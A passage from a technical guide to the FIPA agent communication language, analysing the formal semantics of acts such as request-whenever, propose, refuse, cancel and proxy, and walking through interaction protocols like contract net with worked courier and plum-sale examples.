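FIPA does not specify how often j has to check, or how soon after the change it has to act. If j checked only at 9:00, 11:00 and 13:00, it would see prices of 48, 55 and 51. Under `request-whenever` it would report 55 at 11:00 and nothing at 13:00, because it would have missed the fall at noon. Both versions of j comply with the standard. An agent that needs a guarantee has to negotiate one before it sends the request, and the library defines no parameter for it.

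The formal definitions depart from the English in several places. Despite their names, `request-when` and `request-whenever` are forms of `inform`:

```
<i, request-whenever (j, <j, act>, φ)>  ≡
<i, inform (j, ∀e (Enables(e, Bⱼφ) ⇒ Iᵢ Done(<j, act>)))>
```

Agent i informs j that, whenever some event leads j to believe φ, i intends j to perform the act. Because the trigger is j's belief, j need not send a message about a price rise it never notices. The rational effect is that j believes i has this intention, whereas the rational effect of a plain `request` is that the action is done. A planner that searches the library for acts with the effect `Done(a)` will therefore find `request` but neither of these two.

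The condition also has to become true after the message arrives. If the price is already above 50 at that point, `request-whenever` produces nothing until the price has fallen to 50 or below and risen above 50 again. `request-when` adds the condition that j has never believed φ since the request, so in the same situation it would never produce a message. Agent i should therefore ask for the current price first. The formula for `request-when` uses the predicate `Unique`, which the library does not define.

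The formula for `subscribe` has a more serious fault. It treats a subscription as a `request-whenever` with the condition that there is some value j believes to be the price. If j tracks the price as it goes from 52 to 55, there is such a value both before and after the change, so the condition never becomes newly true. An agent that followed the formula literally would report none of the changes in the table. It would report only when it had lost track of the price and then learned it again. FIPA's correction to the formula in November 2002 did not remove this fault, so developers should implement the English description instead.

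A standing request lasts until i withdraws it with `cancel`, or, in the case of `request-when`, until j has acted.

### Why the receiver might answer

The formulas do not oblige j to do what i asks. By Property 4, j concludes from a request only that i intends the action. According to the library's English description of `request-when`, the receiver should either refuse the commitment or arrange to carry out the action, and should send a `refuse` if it later finds that it cannot. The formula includes no such commitment.

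The rules of cooperation that FIPA left out of its library would supply the missing step. Sadek, Bretier and Panaget (1997), in *ARTIMIS*, count such rules among the axioms from which their system reasons, along with principles of rational behaviour and communication. The basic one, as France Telecom states it in its patent, has this form in FIPA's letters:

```
BⱼIᵢφ ⇒ Iⱼφ
```

If j believes that i intends something, j intends it too. In the proposal to FIPA, Sadek and colleagues add an exception for when j has an objection.

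With this axiom, the agents can complete the exchange about the flight. Agent j receives the question and concludes that i intends to be told whether the flight has arrived. It adopts that intention, checks that it knows the answer and has no reason to think that i does, and then sends the appropriate `inform`. If j does not know, it can still act on i's underlying intention to find out, for example by passing the question to an agent that knows.

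The proposal also included stronger forms of cooperation, which Sadek and colleagues illustrate with a hotel booking. A travel assistant asks for a double room with a bath and satellite television for less than 300 francs. An agent that answers only the literal question replies that there are none. The assistant's user would accept a lesser television or bathroom, so the assistant may have to try nine combinations, all of which fail. A corrective agent replies that there are no double rooms under 300 francs and none with both a bath and satellite television. The assistant can then work out the other answers. A suggestive agent adds that two double rooms are available at 450 francs, one with a bath and the other with satellite television.

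According to *A logic of intention with cooperation principles and with assertive speech acts*, if the hearer is cooperative, the effects of a yes-or-no question follow from an assertion that the speaker intends to know the answer. The same holds for requests. FIPA's definitions suggest this too, because j comes to believe that i intends the delivery whether i requests it or sincerely informs j of the intention. FIPA already defines standing requests as acts of informing the hearer of an intention.

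FIPA had good reason to leave the axiom out of the definitions. A seller should not adopt a buyer's intention to pay as little as possible, but under the axiom it avoids doing so only if it has an objection, and the proposal leaves each agent to define what counts as one. UMBC argued that cooperation belongs to the model of the agent rather than to the language, and that not every agent can be expected to follow the same model. The patent allows such differences, since a programmer can add more specialised rules for a given application. For instance, a courier might adopt the intentions of registered customers and ignore everyone else's.

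## Negotiating, agreeing, refusing and passing messages on

A courier needs a way to tell a customer whether it will take on a request. FIPA's library has acts for agreeing and refusing, and for bargaining, withdrawing a request and sending a message through a middleman. An agent can send these composite acts like any other, but FIPA builds them from four primitives, `inform`, `confirm`, `disconfirm` and `request`. Ten of the library's 16 composite acts, including `agree` and `propose`, are an `inform` with particular content. `cancel` is a `disconfirm`, `cfp` and the two queries are requests, and `refuse` and `propagate` each consist of two acts in sequence.

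An act built on `inform` inherits the preconditions and rational effect of `inform`, so a reader only has to work out the act's content. In the examples below, i is always the customer and j the supplier, whichever is sending the message.

### Selling 50 boxes of plums

Buyer i opens the bargaining with a call for proposals:

```
(cfp
  :sender     (agent-identifier :name i)
  :receiver   (set (agent-identifier :name j))
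  :language   fipa-sl
  :ontology   fruit-market
  :reply-with call1
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name j) (sell plum 50))
      (any ?x (and (= (price plum) ?x) (< ?x 10))))")
```

Formally, this is a question:

```
<i, cfp (j, a, Ref x φ(x))>  ≡  <i, query-ref (j, Ref x ψ(x))>
  where ψ(x) = Iᵢ Done(a, φ(x)) ⇒ Iⱼ Done(a, φ(x))
```

`Ref` stands for `iota`, `any` or `all`. Here a is `<j, act>`, the sale by j, and φ(x) is the condition that the price is x and x is below 10. Agent i asks for a price x such that, if i intends j to sell on that condition, j intends it too. The performative `cfp` supplies the two intentions, so they do not appear in the message's content.

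The rational effect of `cfp` is that j tells i a price. FIPA notes that this is not a proposal, so a planner that searched the library for an act whose effect is a proposal would not find `cfp`. The definition also allows only one unknown, so i can ask for a price or a delivery date but not both. FIPA also leaves out demand curves and free-form replies. The reply must fit the condition. If i calls for a train journey from Frankfurt to Munich, the 10:45 express is a suitable proposal but a flight is not.

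Seller j offers a price of 5:

```
(propose
  :sender      (agent-identifier :name j)
  :receiver    (set (agent-identifier :name i))
  :language    fipa-sl
  :ontology    fruit-market
  :in-reply-to call1
  :reply-with  offer1
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name j) (sell plum 50))
      (= (any ?x (and (= (price plum) ?x) (< ?x 10))) 5))")
```

The second expression repeats the description from the call and equates it with 5. FIPA explains its version of this message as an offer of 50 boxes for $5. The message itself gives only the price of `plum`, so the ontology has to settle whether 5 is the price of one box or of all 50, and in which currency. The formula for the offer is:

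```
<j, propose (i, <j, act>, φ)>  ≡
<j, inform (i, Iᵢ Done(<j, act>, φ) ⇒ Iⱼ Done(<j, act>, φ))>
```

Agent j informs i of a conditional intention: if i intends j to sell at 5, then j intends it too. To take up the offer, i sends an `accept-proposal` with this content:

```
((action (agent-identifier :name j) (sell plum 50))
 (= (price plum) 5))
```

With this message, i informs j that i intends j to make the sale once the price is 5. If j believes i, then j believes both the conditional and its antecedent, so by axiom K it believes that it intends to sell. An agent intends whatever it believes it intends, so j now intends to sell.

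If 5 is too much, i sends a `reject-proposal` containing the action, the condition j offered and a reason. In doing so, i informs j that it does not intend the sale on that condition and that the reason is true.

| Message | What the sender conveys | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| `cfp` from i | "At what price below 10 would you sell, if I wanted you to?" | Whether i wants to buy |
| `propose` from j | "If you intend me to sell at 5, I intend it too." | Whether i accepts the price |
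| `accept-proposal` from i | "I intend you to sell once the price is 5." | Whether i will pay |
| `reject-proposal` from i | "I do not intend you to sell at 5, and this is true: …" | Whether i would buy at 4 |

An acceptance can add details. In FIPA's example, one agent offers to meet at any time on Tuesday, and the other accepts on condition that they meet at 11:00. This works because the offer left the time open. If i accepted the plums on condition that j deliver them today, i's intention would no longer match the one in j's offer, and j would not have declared anything about a sale on those terms. A seller should treat an acceptance like this as a counter-offer.

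### Where the bargaining formulas go wrong

The condition in `propose` is the buyer's intention, which the seller cannot observe. As soon as the buyer, i, decides to buy at 5, the seller, j, is supposed to intend the sale, even though i has not yet sent a message. In *A Formal Framework for Agent Interaction Semantics*, Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings object that the seller would have to know the buyer's mental state. They change the condition to j's belief that i intends the sale, which j can form on receiving an acceptance.

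There is another difficulty if `⇒` is the ordinary "if … then" of logic, which is true whenever its first half is false. Suppose j does not yet intend to sell. It can then believe the conditional only if it believes that i does not intend the sale either. But i knows its own intentions, so j would also have to believe that i already accepts the conditional. An agent may not inform another of something it thinks the other already believes, so j cannot make the proposal. On this literal reading, a seller can properly propose a sale at 5 only if it already intends to sell at that price, whether or not it has a buyer.

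FIPA's English description avoids this result because the proposer will adopt the intention later, once the receiver has announced its own. The revision by Paurobally and colleagues solves only part of the problem. It drops the rule about what the receiver already believes, so an undecided seller may make an offer. But its conditional is true by default until i accepts, so a seller that would never part with its plums may make the same offer without being insincere. Neither formula refers to a later time, as a conditional promise must.

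The call for proposals (`cfp`) has the same weakness. As long as there is no price at which i intends to buy, the conditional is true of every price, so even 50 is a correct answer to a call for prices below 10. Paurobally and colleagues object instead that the precondition of `cfp` requires both agents to intend the sale before anyone has proposed it, which leaves no room for a refusal. This overstates the fault, because the two intentions are part of a conditional that i is only asking about. Their replacement is still better than the original, because it defines a call as a request that the receiver either propose or refuse, which is what agents use it for.

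Their objection to `accept-proposal` is sound. The formula does not mention an earlier offer, so i may accept a proposal that nobody has made, or one that j has withdrawn with a refusal. In either case j learns only that i intends it to act, which it could also have learned from a `request`. Paurobally and colleagues require the accepting agent to believe the conditional that the proposal expresses. A developer who keeps FIPA's definition can get much the same protection by checking that `:in-reply-to` holds the label of a real offer, here `offer1`.

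### Agreeing and accepting

`agree` answers a request in the way that `accept-proposal` answers an offer, and the two formulas are nearly the same:

```
<j, agree (i, <j, act>, φ)>            ≡  <j, inform (i, Iⱼ Done(<j, act>, φ))>
<i, accept-proposal (j, <j, act>, φ)>  ≡  <i, inform (j, Iᵢ Done(<j, act>, φ))>
```

In both agreeing and accepting, the sender informs the receiver of its own intention. As FIPA notes, the two differ formally in who acts. An agent that agrees will perform the action itself, whereas an agent that accepts wants the other agent to perform it.

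The condition φ lets the agents control when the action happens. Suppose j agrees to deliver a box once it believes the box is packed. Agent i can then delay the delivery for as long as it likes and start it by informing j that the box is packed. FIPA recommends this mechanism for a contractor that has to wait until its manager is ready. In the library's example of `agree`, the condition is that the order has low priority. The sender presumably wants to warn that the delivery may take a while, but the formula means that it intends to deliver when the order has low priority.

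Because `agree` is an `inform`, it suits a courier that sometimes refuses better than one that always agrees. If courier j always agrees and believes that i already thinks its agreement likely, the precondition of `inform` fails, and j would have to `confirm` its intention instead. A sensible developer will ignore this distinction, since an agent that has sent a request is waiting for an `agree` or a `refuse`.

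Neither formula creates an obligation. If j drops the delivery for a better offer, j may violate the theory of intention, but i has no claim against j and no way to check for a violation. The plum sale is even more one-sided, because the buyer never mentions an intention to pay and the price appears only as a condition on the sale. *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2002) instead defines a proposal as a conditional request joined to a conditional promise, so acceptance commits both sides and any breach can be observed.

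### Declining

A courier that will not make a delivery has a problem, because the library's act for declining also makes a statement about what is possible:

```
<j, refuse (i, <j, act>, φ)>  ≡
  <j, disconfirm (i, Feasible(<j, act>))>;
  <j, inform (i, φ ∧ ¬Done(<j, act>) ∧ ¬Iⱼ Done(<j, act>))>
```

To refuse, agent j first corrects i's belief that the action is feasible. It then informs i that φ, the reason for refusing, is true, that the action has not taken place, and that j does not intend it to. This fits FIPA's example, in which an agent refuses to reserve a flight from London to Munich because the customer's account holds too little money.

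The formal definition of `refuse` does not suit an agent that is able but unwilling. The precondition of `disconfirm` requires the refusing agent, j, to believe that the action is infeasible. Suppose i asks whether road 7 is open, and j knows the answer but doesn't want to share it. In its English description of `inform-if`, FIPA tells such an agent to send a `refuse`. But j is able to answer, so its refusal would be insincere under the formula. The English description of `refuse` broadens feasibility slightly by treating a request from an agent with insufficient privilege as one that the receiver cannot carry out. That covers an agent whose rules forbid it to answer, but not one that is free to answer and prefers not to.

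Agent j may also fail to meet another precondition of the `disconfirm`, which requires j to believe that i considers the action feasible, or at least probably feasible. An agent may send a request without any view on whether the action is feasible, so a courier whose van has broken down may have no grounds for thinking that i believes it can deliver. The courier then cannot properly refuse, even though it is telling the truth.

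Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings (2004) call FIPA's semantics for refusal obscure in *Verifying the Contract Net Protocol*, an earlier version of their work, and leave feasibility out of their own definition. They define j as refusing when j believes that i wants the action and j does not intend to perform it. A courier who is unwilling and a courier who has no van can both use this act. As a result, i can no longer tell from the act alone whether j is unwilling or unable, which matters to a customer deciding whether to offer more money or look elsewhere.

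An unwilling agent that wants to stay within the 2002 standard can send the honest half of the refusal as an ordinary `inform`:

```
((not (I (agent-identifier :name j)
         (done (action (agent-identifier :name j)
                 (deliver box017 (loc 12 19)))))))
```

The drawback is that a customer's program may check for the performative `refuse` and miss the message. In practice it is better to send the `refuse` and state the true reason. The receiver should then conclude that j will not act, but not that j was unable to.

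### Withdrawing a request

If i no longer needs the delivery, it sends a `cancel`:

```
<i, cancel (j, a)>  ≡  <i, disconfirm (j, Iᵢ Done(a))>
```

This corrects j's belief that i still intends the action, but it is not an instruction to stop. If the van is already on the road, i needs to send a separate `request` that j turn back, and FIPA stresses that j is free to ignore that too. Under the theory of intention, if j adopted i's intention when it received the original request, it now has an intention of its own, which the withdrawn order does not give it grounds to drop. A strictly conforming courier would therefore complete the delivery. Designers have to add the obvious rule that an agent drops an intention it adopted for another agent's sake when that agent loses interest.

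The formula fails altogether for standing requests. In FIPA's example, an agent wants to end a `request-whenever` for the price of widgets, and it quotes that whole act in its `cancel`. Under the formula, the `cancel` means that the sender does not intend to send the standing request. That was already true, because the sender had sent the request and no agent can intend what it believes it has already done. Quoting the price report instead would not help, because the sender would then deny only that it intends a report now, while the standing request covers every future occasion on which the price passes 50.

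In a footnote, FIPA recommends using `cancel` to end a `request-whenever` or a `subscribe`, while acknowledging that the formal model "might not properly capture" what this involves. A receiver should follow the footnote and end the whole standing request or subscription.

### Failed attempts and misunderstood messages

Sometimes j agrees, sets out and does not arrive. It then sends a `failure`, where a is the delivery and φ the reason:

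```
<j, failure (i, a, φ)>  ≡
<j, inform (i, (∃e) Single(e) ∧ Done(e, Feasible(a) ∧ Iⱼ Done(a))
               ∧ φ ∧ ¬Done(a) ∧ ¬Iⱼ Done(a))>
```

Just before the attempt, e, the delivery was feasible and j intended it. Now the delivery has not taken place, j no longer intends it, and φ is true.

The library's example does not meet these conditions. Agent j reports that it failed to open the file `foo.txt` and gives "No such file" as the reason. If the file never existed, opening it was not feasible before the attempt, and j knows this by the time it writes the message. Strictly, j could use `failure` only if somebody had deleted the file in the meantime. A van breaking down on the way would be a much better example.

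In the formula, agent j asserts that the delivery failed and that φ is true, but not that φ caused the failure, so "Paris is the capital of France" would serve as well for φ as "the van has broken down". FIPA acknowledges that its formal model does not express the causal link, and the reasons in `refuse` and `reject-proposal` have the same status. An agent may even give no explanation, by using the constant `true` as its reason. A receiver that wants to act on a reason, for instance by topping up an account after a refused booking, has to rely on the English description.

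The gap between English and logic is widest in `not-understood`:

```
<j, not-understood (i, a, φ)>  ≡
<j, inform (i, φ ∧ (∃x) Bⱼ((ιe Done(e) ∧ Agent(i, e)
               ∧ Bᵢ(Done(e) ∧ Agent(i, e) ∧ (a = e))) = x))>
```

Agent j informs i that φ is true and that j can identify the event that i has just brought about and takes to be action a. (The library reverses the arguments of `Agent`, which are given here in the order that its annex defines.) No part of the formula expresses a failure to understand, and an agent that had understood the message perfectly could believe all of the formula. FIPA concedes that it could not fully capture the meaning of the act, which is awkward because this is the only act that every compliant agent has to implement.

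The next table compares what agent i may conclude about the action it requested when it receives each of these replies. For `not-understood`, this is the action i requested in the message j could not process.

| Reply from j | Has the action taken place? | Was it feasible? | Does j intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refuse` | No | No, in j's view | No |
| `failure` | No | Yes, before the attempt | No longer |
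| `not-understood` | No, but only according to the prose | Unknown | Unknown |

### Sending a message through a middleman

Suppose agent i wants science-fiction films but does not know any agent that supplies them. Agent j is a broker with a register of services, so i sends j a `proxy` containing a description of the agents to contact, a message for them and a condition. In FIPA's example, the description covers all agents registered for video on demand, the message is a `request` that they send science-fiction programmes, and the condition is `true`. A sender could use the condition to limit how many agents the broker contacts.

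```
<i, proxy (j, Ref x δ(x), <j, cact>, φ)>  ≡
<i, inform (j, Iᵢ (∃y)(Bⱼ(Ref x δ(x) = y) ∧ Done(<j, cact (y)>, Bⱼφ)))>
```

`cact` is the communicative act that j is to perform. Agent i informs j that it intends j to identify some y that fits the description and, once j believes φ, to perform the act toward y. The broker names itself as the sender of the new message. If i has put its own name in the embedded message's `:reply-to`, the broker should keep it there so that the servers can answer i directly. Whether answers go to i or back through j depends on the interaction protocol.

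FIPA calls this strong proxying, because the broker has to meet the preconditions of whatever it sends. To pass on the request for films, j must itself intend the servers to send them, since an agent that intends to make a request also intends its effect. To pass on a question, j must not know the answer. Passing on information is the most demanding case. If i wants j to inform the servers that i's account is in credit, j must believe this before it sends the message, and a broker that works for strangers will often have no way of knowing whether it is true.

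Only the broker has to believe what it tells the servers. The precondition of `proxy` concerns only what i intends, so i need not believe that its account is in credit. If the broker mistakenly believes that it is, i can get the falsehood sent to every server without sending an insincere message itself.

Weak proxying relieves the broker of this responsibility. Instead of performing i's act, j informs each server y of what i intends:

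```
<j, inform (y, Iᵢ Done(<i, cact (y)>))>
```

In the account example, j tells the servers that i intends to inform them that the account is in credit. As the broker, j has to believe only that i has this intention, and i's message is good evidence of that. The servers learn who the source is and can decide how far to trust it. This is clearly the better choice for brokers between strangers, but the library has no performative for it. Agent i has to write out in full the `inform` that j should send, in a content language that can express intentions.

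If j's register lists no suitable server, other brokers may know one. With `propagate`, i can reach them all through j. In the formula, D is short for the description `Ref x δ(x)`:

```
<i, propagate (j, D, <i, cact>, φ)>  ≡
  <i, cact (j)>;
  <i, inform (j, Iᵢ (∃y)(Bⱼ(D = y) ∧
      Done(<j, propagate (y, D, <j, cact>, φ)>, Bⱼφ)))>
```

First, i performs the embedded act toward j. In FIPA's example this is a `proxy` like the one above, so j starts looking for video servers. Then i informs j that it wants j to send the same `propagate` to another broker, which does the same. The forwarding broker becomes the sender of both the outer message and the one inside it, so every broker in the chain has to meet the embedded act's preconditions. If the embedded act is an `inform`, the first broker that doubts its content cannot pass the message on.

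`propagate` appears in its own definition, so expanding it never reduces it to primitive acts. Only the condition φ stops the forwarding. The library's example uses `(< (hop-count) 5)`, which limits how many times brokers forward the message. However, the changes FIPA lists for a broker to make before forwarding affect only the names of senders and receivers, and none of the 13 message parameters records a hop count. For the limit to work, brokers have to agree on how to keep count.

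### All 22 acts

FIPA's annex separates primitive and composite acts, which an agent can send, from the two macro acts, which an agent can only plan or request. The last column follows the formulas, except for `subscribe`, which has a faulty formula, so its entry follows the English description.

| Act | Type | Content | Rational effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `accept-proposal` | Composite | Action, condition | Receiver believes that sender intends receiver to act |
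| `agree` | Composite | Action, condition | Receiver believes that sender intends to act |
| `cancel` | Composite | Action | Receiver believes that sender does not intend the action |
| `cfp` | Composite | Action, referential expression | Receiver gives the value asked for, such as a price |
| `confirm` | Primitive | Proposition | Receiver believes the proposition |
| `disconfirm` | Primitive | Proposition | Receiver believes the negation |
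| `failure` | Composite | Action, reason | Receiver believes that the attempt failed |
| `inform` | Primitive | Proposition | Receiver believes the proposition |
| `inform-if` | Macro | Proposition | Receiver believes the proposition or its negation |
| `inform-ref` | Macro | Referential expression | Receiver has a belief about which object fits |
| `not-understood` | Composite | Action, reason | Receiver believes the reason, and that sender noticed the action |
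| `propagate` | Composite | Description of agents, message, condition | Embedded act is done; receiver believes that sender wants it forwarded |
| `propose` | Composite | Action, condition | Receiver believes that sender will act if receiver wants it to |
| `proxy` | Composite | Description of agents, message, condition | Receiver believes that sender wants the message passed on |
| `query-if` | Composite | Proposition | Receiver informs sender whether it is true |
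| `query-ref` | Composite | Referential expression | Receiver informs sender which object fits |
| `refuse` | Composite | Action, reason | Receiver believes that the action is infeasible and that sender does not intend it |
| `reject-proposal` | Composite | Action, condition, reason | Receiver believes that sender does not intend the action on that condition |
| `request` | Primitive | Action | The action is done |
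| `request-when` | Composite | Action, condition | Receiver believes that sender intends the action once the condition comes true |
| `request-whenever` | Composite | Action, condition | Receiver believes that sender intends the action each time the condition comes true |
| `subscribe` | Composite | Referential expression | Receiver believes that sender wants the current value and every change |

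## Running a conversation with the standard interaction protocols

An agent that has sent a `request` or a `cfp` needs to know what replies may come back. It could work this out from the formulas, as ARTIMIS did, but FIPA warns developers in its message specification that using the language without a protocol is "an extremely ambitious undertaking". In its library of protocols, FIPA (2001) explains that developers can either build agents that plan every message from their own goals and beliefs, letting the usual patterns arise by themselves, or fix the patterns in advance so that much simpler agents can take part by following them. Each interaction protocol has an initiator, which opens the conversation, and one or more participants.

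FIPA (2002) published nine protocols as Standards. An agent need not implement them, apart from any that agent management requires, and developers may add others under different names. But an agent that writes a standard name in `:protocol` must follow that protocol.

### The rules that come with a protocol name

A message with a value in `:protocol` belongs to a conversation. The initiator gives the conversation a globally unique `:conversation-id`, which every later message in it must repeat. An initiator with several participants may use one identifier for all of them or a new one for each. If a message has a `:reply-by`, it sets the deadline for the next message, not for the end of the conversation.

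The `:reply-by` deadline applies to the reply, not to the requested action. Warehouse agent i's delivery request set it to 17:00 on 3 December 2002. If courier j agrees at 16:00, it has met the deadline, even if the box arrives a week later. Agent j also sends the next message after the `agree`, so i has no turn in which to set a second deadline. If i needs the box by 17:00, it has to put that time in the request's content.

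### The request protocol and its variants

A conversation under `fipa-request` goes through these steps:

1. Initiator i sends a `request`.
2. Participant j decides whether to do what i asks. If not, it sends a `refuse` and the conversation ends.
3. If j is willing, it may send an `agree`.
4. After trying to perform the action, j sends a `failure`, an `inform` that the action is done, or an `inform` that also gives the result.

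In its diagrams, FIPA labels the last two messages `inform-done` and `inform-result`. Both are ordinary `inform` messages, because these labels are not performatives.

The `agree` is optional because j can finish some actions quickly enough to report the outcome before the time in `:reply-by`. A successful request therefore takes two or three messages. FIPA made the `agree` optional in November 2002, so an initiator written for an earlier version may not handle an `inform` that arrives without an `agree` first.

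Four other protocols vary this pattern.

| Protocol | Opening message | Difference from `fipa-request` |
|---|---|---|
| `fipa-query` | `query-if` or `query-ref` | The final `inform` contains the answer |
| `fipa-request-when` | `request-when` | j has to send the `agree`, then waits for the condition |
| `fipa-subscribe` | `subscribe` | j sends an `inform` after each change until i cancels or j fails |
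| `fipa-propose` | `propose` | The initiator offers to act, and the participant accepts or rejects |

The `request-when` protocol conflicts with the library of acts. If agent j agrees and then finds that it can no longer act, it should send a `refuse` according to the library, but a `failure` according to the protocol. Within the protocol, j should send the `failure`, because an initiator that has received an `agree` is no longer waiting for a refusal. None of the nine protocols covers `request-whenever`.

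For subscriptions, FIPA stresses that the transport service must deliver messages in the order j sent them. Otherwise i might receive an older price of 52 after the current price of 55 and mistake 52 for the current price. None of the 13 message parameters numbers the messages in a conversation, so i could not detect the mistake from them alone.

`fipa-propose` ends with the acceptance or rejection. FIPA expects the initiator to perform the action after an acceptance and then report on it, but the protocol includes no message for the report.

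### Contract net with five couriers

Contract net is a protocol for giving a task to the best bidder. Smith and Davis developed the original pattern, and FIPA added messages for rejection and confirmation. The initiator acts as manager and decides what "best" means, which may be the lowest price, the earliest finish or a fair distribution of work.

Suppose manager i wants a box delivered and sends a separate call to each of couriers A to E at 9:00. The calls are separate because the action in each one names the courier that would perform it. The last column gives the value of `:reply-by`.

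| No. | Time | From and to | Act | Content in brief | Reply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 9:00 | i to A, B, C, D, E | `cfp` | At what price would you deliver? | 10:00 |
| 6 | 9:10 | A to i | `propose` | 40 | 10:30 |
| 7 | 9:20 | D to i | `refuse` | No van available | – |
| 8 | 9:25 | B to i | `propose` | 35 | 10:30 |
| 9 | 9:50 | C to i | `propose` | 50 | 10:30 |
| 10 | 10:04 | E to i | `propose` | 30 | 10:30 |
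| 11 | 10:05 | i to B | `accept-proposal` | Deliver at 35 | 17:00 |
| 12 | 10:05 | i to A | `reject-proposal` | Price too high | – |
| 13 | 10:05 | i to C | `reject-proposal` | Price too high | – |
| 14 | 10:05 | i to E | `reject-proposal` | Bid was late | – |
| 15 | 16:10 | B to i | `inform` | The delivery is done | – |

That makes 15 messages: five calls, five answers, one acceptance, three rejections and one report. If every agent answers, a contract net takes a call and an answer for each agent called, an acceptance or rejection for each bid, and a report from each winner. FIPA's diagram shows only 13 of the 15, omitting E's late bid and its rejection, which FIPA describes only in the accompanying text.

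In this protocol, i can set a deadline for the delivery itself. B does not send an `agree` after the acceptance, so the next message is the report, and the 17:00 deadline in message 11 applies to the report.

The bidders' deadlines are weaker. A's bid is binding, so A has to keep a van free until i answers. A can use `:reply-by` to ask for an answer by 10:30, but FIPA does not say that the bid lapses after that time. A careful bidder would include an expiry time in the conditions of its proposal.

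### Late bids, silence and misunderstandings

E made the lowest bid but lost because it was late. FIPA instructs the manager to reject late proposals automatically and to give the lateness as the reason. Manager i may reject all the bids and issue a new call, but then it also gives up B's offer of 35. E may not have known that it was late, because the bid had to arrive by the deadline on i's clock. If E's clock was five minutes slow, it would have shown 9:59.

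If E had not answered, i would have chosen among the other bids once the deadline had passed. Without a deadline, a single silent courier could keep the manager waiting forever. FIPA has no similar safeguard after the acceptance. By then i has already rejected A and C, and the specification does not define what i should do if 17:00 passes without a message from B. The manager could send B a `query-if` in a new conversation to ask whether the delivery is done, or cancel.

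The receiver of any message in a protocol can answer with `not-understood`. FIPA says this reply "may" end the whole conversation, and that ending it "may" cancel any commitments made in it. Two agents can easily interpret this differently, and one may keep working after the other has given up. FIPA adds that a manager should not necessarily end a contract net because one participant failed to understand, since the others may still be bidding. So if C could not understand the call, i should carry on with the other four.

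A `not-understood` from B does more harm when it answers the acceptance, because i has already rejected the other bidders by then. Delaying those rejections would help only if i knew how long to wait, and B does not acknowledge an acceptance before starting work. A literal reading of FIPA's rule also allows an agent to answer one `not-understood` with another, so developers should make sure their agents never do this.

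Paurobally and colleagues found gaps in an earlier diagram of contract net, drawn as a Petri net, a notation for states and the events that change them. In that diagram, the conversation can never finish if every contractor refuses. FIPA's version avoids this because the manager may choose nobody. They also found a gap that FIPA's version shares. If i splits a load between A and B and only B delivers, nothing defines whether the contract net as a whole has succeeded.

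### Cancelling a conversation

An initiator that wants to withdraw sends a `cancel`, which opens a small sub-protocol that FIPA attached to all nine protocols. The participant answers with an `inform` that the interaction is over, or with a `failure` if it could not end it. This message would withdraw the delivery request:

```
(cancel
  :sender          (agent-identifier :name i)
  :receiver        (set (agent-identifier :name j))
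  :language        fipa-sl
  :ontology        warehouse
  :protocol        fipa-request
  :conversation-id i-42
  :reply-with      cancel1
  :content         "((action (agent-identifier :name j)
                      (deliver box017 (loc 12 19))))")
```

The `:conversation-id` must identify the conversation that i wants to end. FIPA gives no protocol name for the sub-protocol, so keeping the original protocol's name seems safest. The content is also unclear, because the library of acts defines it as the action i no longer wants (here the delivery), while the sub-protocol's diagram shows it as the communicative act i is cancelling (here the `request`). A receiver can avoid this ambiguity by relying on the conversation identifier.

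Suppose j delivers the box and reports it just as i sends the `cancel`. Agent i then receives an `inform` in conversation `i-42`. If it checks only the performative and the conversation identifier, it will wrongly conclude that j has called off the delivery. The message above has a `:reply-with` to prevent this mistake. Only an answer to the cancellation should have `cancel1` in its `:in-reply-to`.

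Only the initiator can cancel. A courier that wants to get out of an accepted bid has to send a `failure`.

The library's formula for `cancel` does not fit standing requests. In *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction*, Poslad (2007) finds a similar difficulty with cancelling a whole conversation, because each act in it is over as soon as the agent has sent it. In practice, the shared conversation identifier solves this by showing that the initiator wants to end everything that followed from the opening message. Poslad's table of protocols lists `fipa-subscribe` and `fipa-propose` as not cancellable, but the 2002 specifications provide for cancelling both, and cancelling is the normal way to end a subscription.

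### Bidding in several rounds

Under `fipa-iterated-contract-net`, the manager may issue a revised call to some of the bidders instead of accepting a bid. Suppose i rejects C and E after the first round, then asks A and B for a price below 35. A offers 33 and B offers 32, so i rejects A's bid and accepts B's, and B delivers. The first round takes 12 messages and the second takes seven. In total, i saves 3 on the price but needs four more messages than if it had accepted a bid in the first round.

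The process ends when the manager accepts one or more bids, rejects them all without a new call, or receives only refusals. FIPA does not specify whether earlier bids remain binding after a new call. If A and B had both refused the second call, i might have tried to accept B's earlier offer of 35, but B might no longer have been bound by it. A manager that asks for better offers should therefore assume that it may lose the ones it has.

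### Brokers and recruiters

In both `fipa-brokering` and `fipa-recruiting`, the initiator sends a `proxy` message to a middleman, which first agrees or refuses. If it agrees but finds no suitable agent, it sends a `failure`. If it finds any, it opens a separate conversation with each one, using the protocol named in the message embedded in the `proxy`.

The two protocols differ in who receives the answers. A broker collects them and relays them to the initiator. A recruiter tells the agents it contacts to answer either the initiator directly or a third agent the initiator designated. If the embedded message is an `inform`, there may be no answers, in which case the two protocols are equivalent.

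A broker has more to do than a recruiter. It must remember the sender, the `:conversation-id` and the `:reply-with` of the original `proxy` so that it can label the answers correctly. It may forward each answer separately or combine them, and it must decide what to do if they contradict one another. In recruiting, the agent that receives the answers has to deal with any contradictions.

Relaying a failure is particularly risky. Suppose a broker has found three video servers for customer i. One server reports a failure while the other two are still preparing their lists of films. If the broker forwards the `failure` unchanged, i will conclude that the brokering itself has failed, close the conversation and perhaps discard the two lists when they arrive. FIPA warns brokers against this, although it also lists `failure` among the replies a broker may relay. The broker can instead wait and combine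 the results, or send an `inform` saying that one server has failed.

FIPA's documents are inconsistent about conversation identifiers in recruiting. Under the protocol, the recruiter should give each new conversation the identifier of the original one, so that the initiator recognises the answers. But in the example of `proxy` in FIPA's library of acts, the outer message belongs to conversation `vod-brokering-1` and the embedded request to `request-vod-1`. FIPA gave both documents Standard status on the same day, so an initiator should be ready for answers under either identifier.

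### English and Dutch auctions

In FIPA's English auction, the auctioneer announces the start and sends all the buyers a `cfp` message with a price below the expected market value. Buyers bid with `propose` messages, and each time one bids, the auctioneer sends a new `cfp` with a higher price. Because agents can't see who bid first, as people in an auction room can, the auctioneer sends an `accept-proposal` to the bidder it has chosen and a `reject-proposal` to any others at that price. The auction ends when nobody bids.

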